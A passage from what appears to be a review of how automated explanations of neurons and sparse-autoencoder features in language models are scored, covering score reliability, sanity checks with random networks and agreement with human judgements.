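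Differences between corpora are harder to interpret than differences between draws. A feature for programming terms may be easier to explain on code than on Wikipedia, in which case its score should differ between the two. Van der Ben and colleagues argue that this cannot fully explain the differences, because scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. The corpus also affects which features a researcher can score. Of the Pythia features they sampled, 258 were active somewhere in the Pile passages but only 215 in the Wikipedia passages.

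### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a check to run before treating a difference in scores as a difference between SAEs. The researcher scores the same features several times, changing only one factor, by default the random draw. The scores pass if their ICC is at least 0.5 and the lift of the top-ranked features is at least 2. They also recommend that papers report the corpus, how the passages were selected, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability.

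None of the four scores in the study would pass this check across draws, since the highest ICC was 0.35. Averaging over several draws is one remedy. If the draws are independent, averaging m of them divides the variance within features by m, and the reliability of the average is

m·ICC / [1 + (m − 1)·ICC].

By this formula, detection would need five draws to reach 0.5 on Pythia and 14 on Apertus. Larger test sets should help for the same reason. Paulo and colleagues tested each explanation on ten times as many passages, so their detection scores are probably more reliable than these.

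The study used one scorer, one layer of each model and between 100 and 267 features per condition. Scores for the same explanations change with the size of the scorer, so varying the scorer would probably have made the scores even less stable. Unreliable scores also cannot agree closely with human ratings of the same features.

### Errors in the most confident explanations

A perfectly repeatable score can still be too high. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8, then built new test text from each explanation.

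To find false alarms, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and had it write a sentence containing each one. To find misses, they searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each phrase fit the explanation. They checked the data by hand and found that more than 95% of the sentences were valid.

The explanations that Huang and colleagues tested had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. About a third of the phrases that fit an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the phrases that activated it did not fit. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons, so the explanations did contain information about their own neurons.

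The errors sometimes suggest a better explanation. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to days of the week. The neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days that didn't activate it had no "on" before them. Another neuron, supposedly for minor changes, was about as active on words for major ones.

An explanation can make these errors and still get a high simulation score, because the random excerpts in the original test rarely contain the cases that a broad explanation gets wrong. The test by Huang and colleagues samples those cases directly. It is also stricter about misses because it counts any activation above zero as active, whereas OpenAI claimed only that such explanations covered most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. This difference may explain some of the low recall. The low precision is harder to explain this way, because even a very weak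 activation would have counted as a success.

F1 and simulation scores had a correlation of −0.1 within the sample. But all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and a relationship that is clear over the whole range can disappear within such a narrow band. Simulation scores may therefore still be useful for telling good explanations from bad ones.

### Measures that fail to penalise broad explanations

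Oikarinen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in the measures themselves. They used neurons with labels marking which inputs contain each neuron's concept. In one test, they removed about half of the positive labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow. In the other, they added random positive labels until there were about twice as many, as if it were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a measure's score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real networks and among simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

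Only five of the 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation, F1, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the Jaccard index applied to inputs). For some of the measures, the table shows the share of real neurons whose score fell.

| Measure | Half of the labels removed | Number of labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
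| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Pearson correlation, top-and-random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Pearson correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy fails because features are rare. Suppose a feature is active on a fraction q of inputs and the original labels match it exactly. Doubling the positive labels leaves recall at 1 and wrongly labels a fraction q/(1 − q) of the inactive inputs. Balanced accuracy becomes

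1 − ½·q/(1 − q).

If the feature is active on one input in 1,000, this score is 0.9995, even though half of the positive labels are now wrong. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, and the correlation to about 0.71.

Pearson correlation passed Oikarinen and colleagues' tests when they used all inputs, and failed when they combined the strongest inputs with a few random ones. This is further evidence that the weakness of the original simulation score comes from its test passages. Sampling inputs evenly would avoid the problem, but rare features would require a very large sample. Finding 100 active passages for a feature that is active in one passage in 1,000 would require sampling about 100,000 passages.

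A second test used neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, to check how well each measure ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores close to 0. Pearson correlation did best, at 0.88. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80, and correlation on top-and-random inputs scored 0.66.

These tests show which errors a measure can miss, but not how often published explanations contain them. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The tests that removed or added labels used only known labels, so their results don't reflect mistakes a language model might make when applying an explanation.

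The *FADE* framework combines purity with three other measures, called clarity, responsiveness and faithfulness, instead of choosing a single best one. They cover the description itself, the feature's reaction to examples of the concept, and the feature's causal role in the model's output. In the framework's experiments, methods that relied on one measure, such as simulation, often produced incomplete or misleading descriptions.

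### What happens when a feature changes

An explanation can correctly describe which text activates a feature without describing the feature's effect on the model. Huang and colleagues tested for an effect by copying activations from one run of the model to another. For example, GPT-2 XL might read "The year after 2000 is" and then "The year after 2023 is". During the second run, the researchers replace a neuron's activation with its value from the first. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the output should change from 2024 to 2001.

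They built such tasks for numbers, verbs, places, names, expressions of time and plurals, usually two per concept. For each concept, they ranked neurons by GPT-4's confidence that the concept explained them, then swapped the activations of growing shares of the ranking. In most tasks, this had about the same effect as swapping the activations of randomly chosen neurons. Numbers were an exception, but even there, choosing neurons that were active on the relevant words and inactive on others was simpler and worked much better.

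GPT-4's explanations were therefore little better than chance as a guide to which neurons to change when editing a model. The neurons may still have a causal role, because swapping all of them together did change the model's answers. The information was present but spread over many neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough. A neuron may also matter for tasks they did not try, and the results may not apply to SAE features.

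Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring to grade explanations of a feature's effect. The subject model continues the same prompts with and without a change to the feature, usually an increase in its activation. A scorer then reads the text and assigns a probability to the explanation z. The score is the average difference in log-probability:

log p(z | text with the change) − log p(z | text without it).

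If strengthening a feature makes the model write about food, a scorer that has read the changed text should assign a higher probability to the explanation "makes the model write about food". Stronger interventions usually have more obvious effects, so scores are comparable only between interventions of similar strength.

Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. A feature whose activating text is easy to describe is therefore no more likely to have an easily described effect, and may be slightly less likely to. This makes sense if some features mainly detect patterns in the input and others mainly prepare the output. For example, a feature that raises the probability of one particular next word could be active in many otherwise unrelated contexts, so it would score poorly on fuzzing even though its effect is simple. The correlation is too weak to predict one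 score from the other, so a researcher who needs to know a feature's effect has to measure it.

### Random networks and random directions

Researchers also take high scores as evidence that an SAE has found something the subject model learned. One test is to score features from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output.

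For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random networks overlapped. They differed more in smaller models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores separated trained single-layer networks from random ones.

A further control explains where the high scores come from. Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random input vector every time a token occurred, so that two occurrences of "papers" had nothing in common. Scores fell almost to chance. The random networks lack learned computation, but they still receive the same vector for "papers" each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to it. An explanation that names the word then predicts the feature well. The features from random networks included ones for "papers", "trainers" and "small".

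Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of a feature's activation over tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ·log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones, it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

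The high scores in random networks are valid, because the score measures only whether an explanation predicts a feature's activations. "The word *papers*" can be a correct explanation of a feature in an untrained network. A high average score therefore does not prove that the SAE has recovered learned computation. Heap and colleagues' entropy results indicate that SAEs do find more in trained models than in random ones, and their paper does not claim otherwise.

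Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, each feature started with a random direction and had to stay within about 37 degrees of it throughout training. GPT-4o mini wrote explanations for 200 features of each SAE and judged 50 active and 50 random inactive passages per feature. On Gemma 2 2B, the restricted SAE averaged 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained one.

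This result is less surprising than it sounds. A 37-degree limit still leaves room for learning, since up to 36% of a direction's squared length can come from outside the random starting direction. More importantly, the limit applied only to the decoder. The encoder, which determines when each feature is active, could still learn freely, and the accuracy depends only on when a feature is active. The accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether the decoder's direction matches anything in the model.

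When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Scores did fall when the activation patterns were largely random, but a sizeable minority of these features could still pass for interpretable. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation, not as a verdict on SAEs. They suggest that anyone proposing a new kind of SAE should show that it clearly outperforms its partly random versions.

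## How closely model scores agree with human judgement

Even a sound and repeatable score shows only how well a language model could use an explanation. To learn whether the score also holds for human readers, researchers have compared model scores with human judgements of the same features. In some studies people stated preferences or gave ratings, and in others they did the same task as the model. Studies that compare human-written and model-written explanations, such as the one by Choi and colleagues, do not answer this question, because a model scores both kinds.

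### Preferences and ratings

Bills and colleagues made an early comparison of model scores with human judgement because they were concerned about steganography, in which an explanation carries information to the simulator in a form people cannot read. Such an explanation could score well even if a person could not understand it. Bills and colleagues credit contractors with writing and evaluating explanations for these experiments. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred the explanations that scored well.

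This makes a private code unlikely as the main source of high scores. It is weaker evidence that people could have predicted the neurons' activations, because participants' ratings of explanations in Hase and Bansal's experiment did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

Paulo and colleagues compared human ratings with the simulation score and four of the scores they had proposed. Each rater read an explanation beside a passage and chose one of four options: the explanation was unrelated to the text, vaguely related, present in the text but incomplete, or a description of the tokens' activation. The human score for an explanation was its average rating over at least five passages. The study covered 81 explanations and 700 passages, an average of between eight and nine passages per explanation. The intervals below are approximate and based on the sample size.

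| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.43 to 0.73 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.42 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.10 to 0.51 |

Surprisal and embedding scores clearly agree less with human judgement than fuzzing, simulation and detection scores do. Fuzzing's lead over simulation and detection is less certain. If fuzzing agreed with people no better than those two do, a gap this large would still appear in roughly one in ten samples of 81.

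The raters saw the explanation and the passage together and judged the fit, without having to predict anything. The four options seem to suit only passages that activate the feature, and a person who sees only those passages cannot notice that an explanation also fits much inactive text. For the "stop" feature, the broad explanation "the word *stop*" could earn a high rating on every active passage, while "*stop* after *don't*" would lose points whenever the passage contained "won't stop". In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies of image models for the same reason. Raters in those studies compared explanations with a neuron's most activating images, which the paper says measures only recall.

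Paulo and colleagues do not identify the raters in their main text or give a figure for how well the raters agreed. Both matter for interpreting a correlation of 0.69.

A correlation of that size also allows many individual disagreements. On Neuronpedia, one user complained that GPT ranked its own explanation first even though the explanation missed an important part of the feature's behaviour. Another wrote that "the correct answer got a very low ranking". These are anecdotes, and the users may have been wrong.

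### Finding the passage that does not belong

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, gave people and models the same task. It is based on an older test for topic models, in which people look for the word that does not belong. They regard human evaluation as the gold standard and consider model evaluators valid only if their judgements correlate strongly with people's.

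The reader sees five passages of 32 tokens, but no explanation of the feature. Four activate the feature at a similar strength and have their active tokens marked. The fifth, the intruder, activates some other feature but not this one, and has random tokens marked. The reader has to pick the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. A feature's score is the share of intruders the reader finds.

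The features came from SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model with 135 million parameters. Paulo and Belrose were the human judges themselves, and usually judged 10 to 20 sets of passages per feature. They found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

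Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task with at least 50 sets per feature. Over 56 features, the Spearman correlation between its accuracy and human accuracy was 0.85, with an interval of about 0.75 to 0.91. The Pearson correlations with the human scores were 0.84 for Claude, 0.83 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.78 for QwQ 32B, 0.77 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so it had little ability to distinguish one feature from another.

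Paulo and Belrose also computed ordinary fuzzing and detection scores for the same features, this time as F1 scores. The table gives each score's Pearson correlation with accuracy on the intruder task.

| | Human accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy on the same task | 0.84 | – |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Human and model accuracy on the intruder task have a correlation of 0.84. Fuzzing scores, which also come from a model, correlate only slightly better with the model's intruder accuracy (0.74) than with people's (0.69). Much of the disagreement between human accuracy and fuzzing scores therefore comes from the difference between the tasks. For example, fuzzing needs a written explanation, and a bad explanation can lower the score of a feature that people find easy to recognise.

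For the same reason, the correlation of 0.85 shows only that Claude and a person found the same features easy to recognise from examples. It is not direct evidence about explanations, and a person might still struggle with a written explanation that Claude could use.

The intruders were also fairly easy to spot. If four passages contain "don't stop" or "won't stop" and the intruder is about baking, a reader who thinks the feature responds to every "stop" will choose correctly, and so will one who has noticed the negation. Two readers can therefore be equally accurate but have different ideas of the feature. A harder intruder, such as a passage about a bus stop, would distinguish them.

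The marks may also help, since a rule based only on whether the marks formed one unbroken span beat the language models on Neuronpedia's GPT-2 fuzzing runs. People and models could both use such a cue in the intruder task. If the cue worked better for some features than for others, it would raise the correlation between human and model scores without any shared understanding of the text. The people in this study also knew how the intruders had been made.

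### People as simulators

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had people explain two features and then simulate them. One feature was active on tree branches and the other on water. Both came from a sparse autoencoder trained on the internal states of an image model as it processed photographs of birds.

The automated version divides each photograph into 16 patches, and a captioning model describes each patch. Google's Gemma reads captions from five photographs alongside the feature's activations and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on captions from new photographs, and the score is the usual correlation between predicted and actual activations.

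The participants worked from the photographs instead of captions. For each feature, they studied five photographs with the activation printed on every patch and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. They then labelled every patch of ten new photographs as low, medium or high. The task took 25 minutes on average for just two features. The researchers removed participants whose explanations were missing or very vague for both features, which left 16 of the original 21.

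| Feature | Gemma's score | Participants' average score | Standard deviation between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

Gemma scored higher than the participants on both features, although captions leave out much of what is in a photograph. Gemma and the participants each used their own explanations, so the gap could come from writing the explanation or from applying it. Most participants identified branches and water, which suggests they found predicting activations harder than explaining the features.

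Chiaburu and colleagues also compared Gemma with the participants photograph by photograph and found a correlation of 0.62 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87). This covers only 14 photographs, because the feature was inactive throughout the other six, which left a correlation undefined. Gemma correctly identified four of those six as inactive, and seven of the 16 participants identified all or nearly all of them.

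The 14 points are photographs, so the correlation mainly shows that Gemma tended to do well on the same photographs as people. Two features are too few to tell whether Gemma ranks features in the same order as people. The evidence is therefore too thin to support the paper's claim that the automated score captures explanation quality as people perceive it.

### Order and level

The studies differ in who the people were, what they did and what the researchers compared.

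| Study | People | What the people did | What the model did | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | Contractors | Stated preferences | Predicted activations | Explanations of neurons |
| Paulo and colleagues | Not identified in the main text | Rated the fit of explanations | Took five different tests | 81 explanations |
| Paulo and Belrose | The authors | Picked the intruder | Picked the intruder | 56 features |
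| Chiaburu and colleagues | 16 survey participants | Predicted activations from photographs | Predicted activations from captions | Two features, 14 photographs |

The correlations measure only how similarly models and people rank the features. If a model's accuracy were 20 percentage points below a person's on every feature, the correlation would still be 1. Model scores could then be a good way to find the features that people understand best, but using them to count the features above a fixed threshold would give too low a number for people.

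Neither models nor people always scored higher. Gemma outperformed the survey participants, but Paulo and Belrose were mostly more accurate than Claude on the intruder task. They consider this good news because it suggests that models are not finding convoluted patterns that people cannot see. Their result supports this as a general tendency, though a model could still find such patterns in a minority of features.

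The human lead may also be smaller for other people, because Paulo and Belrose had far more experience with SAE features than an ordinary reader. A person could remember earlier sets of passages for the same feature, while Claude saw each set with no memory of the others. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the features to reduce this advantage.

The evidence is also limited by the age of the models tested. Chiaburu and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 (2026), but most of the other evidence comes from GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and models of similar age, which are much weaker than current ones. In the intruder study, the weakest model agreed least with people, so better models may agree more closely. However, a model much better than people at finding patterns could also do well on features that people do not understand, which would lower its agreement with them.

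### How well people agree with each other

Agreement between people provides a benchmark for agreement between people and models. Two people did the intruder task on a smaller set of 40 features, and their scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's, about as high as the correlation between the two people, but only 0.69 with the other's.

Each person saw only three to five sets of passages per feature, which is very few for estimating an accuracy. Suppose that readers' true accuracies vary between features with a mean μ and a variance v. If a reader sees n independent sets per feature, the reliability of the measured accuracies is

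v / [v + (μ(1 − μ) − v)/n].

The second term in the denominator is the noise from having only n right-or-wrong answers. A mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.25 roughly fit the human results in the main study. With four sets per feature, the reliability is then about 0.60, so the scores of two equally skilled people who saw different sets should correlate at only about 0.60.

The reported 0.87 is much higher, probably because both people answered the same sets of passages, so an unusually easy or hard set affected both of their scores. In that case, 0.87 measures how closely the two people agree about those particular sets, and their agreement about the features in general could be lower.

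The two people were also experts. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much noisier the judgements of outside participants can be. The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each one 15 images and an explanation of a neuron in an image model. The workers selected the images that contained the concept in the explanation. The researchers then correlated these answers with the neuron's activations, so the workers acted as human simulators.

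Agreement between the workers was low. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (P − P₀) / (1 − P₀)

where P is the observed rate of agreement and P₀ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The appendix of *Beyond Top Activations* gives these values:

| Raters | Explanations | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the authors | Test neurons with clear concepts | 0.774 |
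| Crowd workers | Test neurons with clear concepts | 0.395 |
| Crowd workers | ResNet-50 neurons in the main study | 0.274 |
| Crowd workers | Vision transformer neurons in the main study | 0.191 |

The authors agreed much better than the workers did on the test neurons, so part of the noise comes from careless or inexpert answers. The further drop in the main study is also partly due to explanations that gave the workers nothing to apply, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", a description that one automated explainer sometimes produced.

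When a concept is rare, even a modest error rate can greatly lower the score of a correct explanation. In the 2025 version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that workers gave the wrong answer for about 13% of images, even with clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose a concept is present in one image in 1,000 and a neuron is active on exactly those images. Out of 1,000 random images, a worker with this error rate would wrongly select about 130 and usually select the one correct image. The concept explains the neuron perfectly, but the correlation between the worker's answers and the neuron's activity would be only about 0.07. A majority vote of three workers with independent errors would raise it to about 0.14.

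Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the number of human ratings needed in two ways. They showed workers more of the images that were likely to matter for the correlation, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They report that this cut the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. They also combined several workers' answers using an estimate of the workers' error rate, which they say cut the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three.

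One version of the second method starts from a guess by SigLIP, the image model that is also used as an automated simulator. This makes the answers more accurate, but the combined result is no longer an independent check on SigLIP. The effect is visible in the scores of five methods for explaining neurons in the vision transformer. The automated scores come from the 2025 version of the study and the others from the 2026 version.

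| Explanation method | SigLIP alone | Crowd workers, majority vote | Crowd workers combined with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.121 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.104 | 0.157 |
| MAIA | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.126 |
| INVERT | 0.134 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The combined scores rank the methods in the same order as SigLIP alone. The majority vote gives the same top two but puts MAIA last instead of third. The standard errors of the workers' scores are around 0.015, so the differences among the lower three methods could easily be due to chance. The human and SigLIP scores therefore agree on the top two methods on these neurons, but the human data are too noisy to check the order of the other three.

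Human judgements are not always more accurate than a model's. In tests on neurons with clear concepts, with ImageNet's labels taken as the truth, SigLIP alone estimated an explanation's correlation about as accurately as 800 crowd judgements did. Crowd workers alone became the most accurate option above roughly 1,000 judgements per neuron. At $0.004 per judgement, that is about $4 per neuron, which is affordable for a sample of a few hundred neurons. SigLIP may not compare as well with crowd workers on vague or unusual concepts, for which ImageNet has no labels.

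### How unreliable scores limit agreement

Noise in either set of scores lowers the correlation between them. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two measurements, and their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

Unreliable measurements tend to lower the observed correlation, an effect statisticians call attenuation. The true correlation is the one that perfectly reliable measurements would have, and it cannot be more than 1. The observed correlation should therefore not exceed √(R₁ × R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, apart from chance variation in the sample.

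In the intruder task, under the same assumptions as before, human accuracies from 15 sets per feature have a reliability of about 0.85, and Claude's from 50 sets have a reliability of about 0.95. The highest correlation to expect between them is therefore √(0.85 × 0.95), or about 0.90. The observed correlation of 0.85 is close to that limit, so most of the remaining disagreement could be noise. Noise may also explain why the four larger models had correlations of 0.85 to 0.91 with one another but only 0.77 to 0.84 with the human, who saw far fewer sets.

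Paulo and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing scores and human ratings, which is higher than expected from the reliability of fuzzing measured in another study. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing's reliability across random draws was 0.349 on Pythia. With that reliability, the correlation should be at most √0.349, or about 0.59, even if human ratings were perfectly reliable and people and fuzzing measured exactly the same thing. Chance alone could explain the difference in a sample of 81 explanations, but only if the human ratings contained almost no noise. It is much more likely that fuzzing scores were more reliable in the study by Paulo and colleagues. A correlation of 0.69 would require a reliability of at least 0.69², or about 0.48.

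One obvious difference between the studies is the number of examples. Van der Ben and colleagues drew ten active passages for each feature, while Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive passages per feature in their main tests. If Paulo and colleagues used the same number for the scores they compared with human ratings, each score was based on about ten times as many examples. By the formula for averaging independent draws, that increase would raise the reliability of fuzzing from 0.349 to 0.84. The table repeats the calculation for three scores, assuming perfect human ratings.

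| Score | Reliability across draws on Pythia | Highest correlation to expect | Highest with ten times the examples | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | −0.02 | About 0 | About 0 | 0.60 |

The difference in the number of examples can explain why the two studies disagree about fuzzing and detection, but not about simulation. If a score shows no stable differences between features, averaging more samples of it cannot create any. The simulation tests must therefore have differed, perhaps because Van der Ben and colleagues, judging by the prompt they printed, asked for one number per passage instead of one per token.

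Their reliability figures also include differences between explanations of the same feature, because each draw used a new explanation. If those explanations varied in quality, 0.349 understates the reliability of a fixed explanation's score. The study by Paulo and colleagues did not have this source of noise, because people and models judged the same fixed explanation.

The reliability of the human ratings is the largest unknown. If fuzzing scores had a reliability of 0.84 and the ratings were perfectly reliable, the observed correlation of 0.69 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.75. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7, which is plausible for averages over eight or nine passages, the true correlation would be about 0.90.

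## Why a model simulator and a human reader can diverge

A model and a person could get different scores using the same explanation even if the measurements had no noise, because they have different knowledge and skills. In some methods, the explainer has also learned to write for a model. Some of these differences raise the model's score above a person's and others lower it, so no single correction converts one score into the other.

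### Answers from the simulator's own knowledge

A simulator can score well with a poor explanation if it can predict the likely answer without it. The clearest evidence comes from tests in which the simulator predicts a network's outputs. One of these, the 2025 framework ConSim, tests explanations that describe a text classifier through concepts, some of them SAE features. A language model is given the concepts that the classifier links to each class, sometimes with examples of the classifier's predictions, and then predicts how the classifier will label new texts.

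In 2026 Poché and colleagues, including two of ConSim's creators, re-examined the framework on six datasets of texts such as film reviews, news stories and short biographies. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score 0.5.

Simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets without explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions, given only a task description and the class names. If the classifier is right on 50 texts and wrong on 50, a score of 0.7 means the simulator matched at least 20 of the 50 mistakes. The simulator and the classifier probably make mistakes on the same texts, such as ambiguous ones. Balancing right and wrong answers, as Hase and Bansal did with human participants, is therefore not enough when the reader tends to make the same mistakes as the model.

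Adding explanations made little difference. With the main simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, the gains were statistically significant but small compared with the variation between experiments. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons as the classes, one method's word list for dentists included "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another's included "Dentistry" and "teeth", yet both methods averaged 0.712. Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. Instructing the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

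These results suggest that the simulators mostly solved the classification task on their own. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not prove that the simulators did not use the explanations, which may have contained little new information for them. The simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make more use of explanations.

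A simple model shows what prior knowledge does to a score. Suppose the simulator answers a share λ of the items from its own knowledge, with accuracy k, and the rest from the explanation, with accuracy e. Its score is

λ·k + (1 − λ)·e.

Two explanations might give accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 if the simulator relied on them completely. If it instead uses prior knowledge for 80% of the items, with an accuracy of 0.7 on those, the scores become 0.74 and 0.66. Prior knowledge thus raises the bad explanation's score and lowers the good one's.

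One version of ConSim is meant to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as Class_1, so the simulator must work out what each label means from the explanations and examples. Poché and colleagues tested this version with a baseline in which the only concept for each class was the class's own name. The baseline beat every real explanation method, although the simulator could learn from it only what each label meant, such as "surgeon" for Class_0, and nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

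Once the simulator knows what the labels mean, it can go back to classifying the texts itself. A person could do the same, so this is a flaw in the test rather than a difference between models and people. Disguising the label names would not fully fix this flaw, because synonyms and related words also reveal which class is which.

A calculus lesson would help a reader predict a model's answers to calculus questions, even though it contains no information about the model. Mills and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and tried to avoid the problem by choosing questions without a correct answer. Their benchmark, ALMANACS, uses unusual scenarios on 12 topics, including moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. To predict the subject model's answer to a scenario, GPT-4 is given ten similar scenarios, each with the model's answer and an explanation. It gets no explanation for the new scenario, since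 that might give away the answer.

On average, none of the four explanation methods that Mills and colleagues tested beat the control without explanations. On hiring decisions, GPT-4's error in predicting the smaller of two subject models was 0.02 without explanations and 0.02 or 0.03 with them. Always predicting that model's average answer gave an error of 0.14. GPT-4 could therefore predict well without explanations, even though the questions had no correct answer. It did improve when the researchers gave it explanations they knew to be true, so it could use good ones.

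### What carries over to predicting activations

Prior knowledge helps a simulator much less when it has to predict a feature's activations. It may correctly classify a film review as positive, but without an explanation it cannot identify which of a million features is being tested. Chen's controls support this, since shuffling the explanations brought simulation scores close to zero. A simulator therefore cannot do well at feature scoring from prior knowledge alone, as it can in ConSim, at least when the test passages contain no other cues.

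The problem of explanations leaking class names doesn't carry over in the same form either. Naming the tokens that activate a feature describes the feature, whereas naming a class reveals nothing about how a classifier works. The test is supposed to reward explanations such as "the word *stop* after *don't* or *won't*."

A simulator's training can still help it predict activations from a vague explanation. Suppose the explanation of the "stop" feature is "determination to continue". A language model might predict that the feature is active on "stop" in "I won't stop", because it has learned regularities similar to the subject model's or because its training data described such features. A person might mark the whole phrase, or pick "keep going" instead. The model would then score higher, partly because of information from its training rather than from the explanation.

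Testing with a shuffled explanation cannot reveal how much the simulator's own knowledge helps, because that knowledge is useful only in combination with the right explanation. Comparing several unrelated simulators would be more informative, and comparing them with people would be better still. If only one simulator can predict activations well from a vague description, most of its accuracy probably doesn't come from the description.

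Prior knowledge can also lower a score. Huang and colleagues' neuron for days of the week was active on days that followed the word "on". A simulator that expects a feature for weekdays might mark every weekday even if the explanation includes that restriction. An accurate explanation of an odd feature would then score lower with the simulator than it could with a careful human reader.

### How much of a score comes from the reader

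A better reader predicts activations more accurately from the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues varied the model that read the explanations in one experiment and their author in another. The table shows the median simulation scores from both.

| Author of the explanations | Simulator | Median simulation score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 0.26 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 70B | 0.29 |
| Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 |
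| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 70B | 0.30 |
| A person | Llama 70B | 0.36 |

Using Claude instead of Llama 70B as the simulator raised the median score by 0.04, while using Claude to write the explanations raised it by only 0.01. A researcher who scored two explainers with different simulators could easily mistake the effect of a better simulator for that of a better explainer. The human-written explanations had the highest median score, so a model can make good use of text that no one optimised for it. These figures cover only about 100 features.

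How much the reader matters depends on the task. Claude had no such advantage over Llama 70B on fuzzing or detection, which are easier and so leave less room for a better reader to score higher. In Poché and colleagues' experiments, explanations helped three of the four simulators slightly but did not help Llama 3.1 8B.

These comparisons between models don't show whether a model's score will be higher or lower than a person's. That depends on what the explanation and the test require.

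Specialist vocabulary in an explanation usually favours the model over a human reader. Paulo and colleagues' explanation about web addresses with "query parameters" is clear to a programmer but not to everyone. A person who doesn't know the term could still do well on fuzzing, but not on simulation. A glossary would help them, so a low human score caused by vocabulary doesn't mean that people can't understand the feature.

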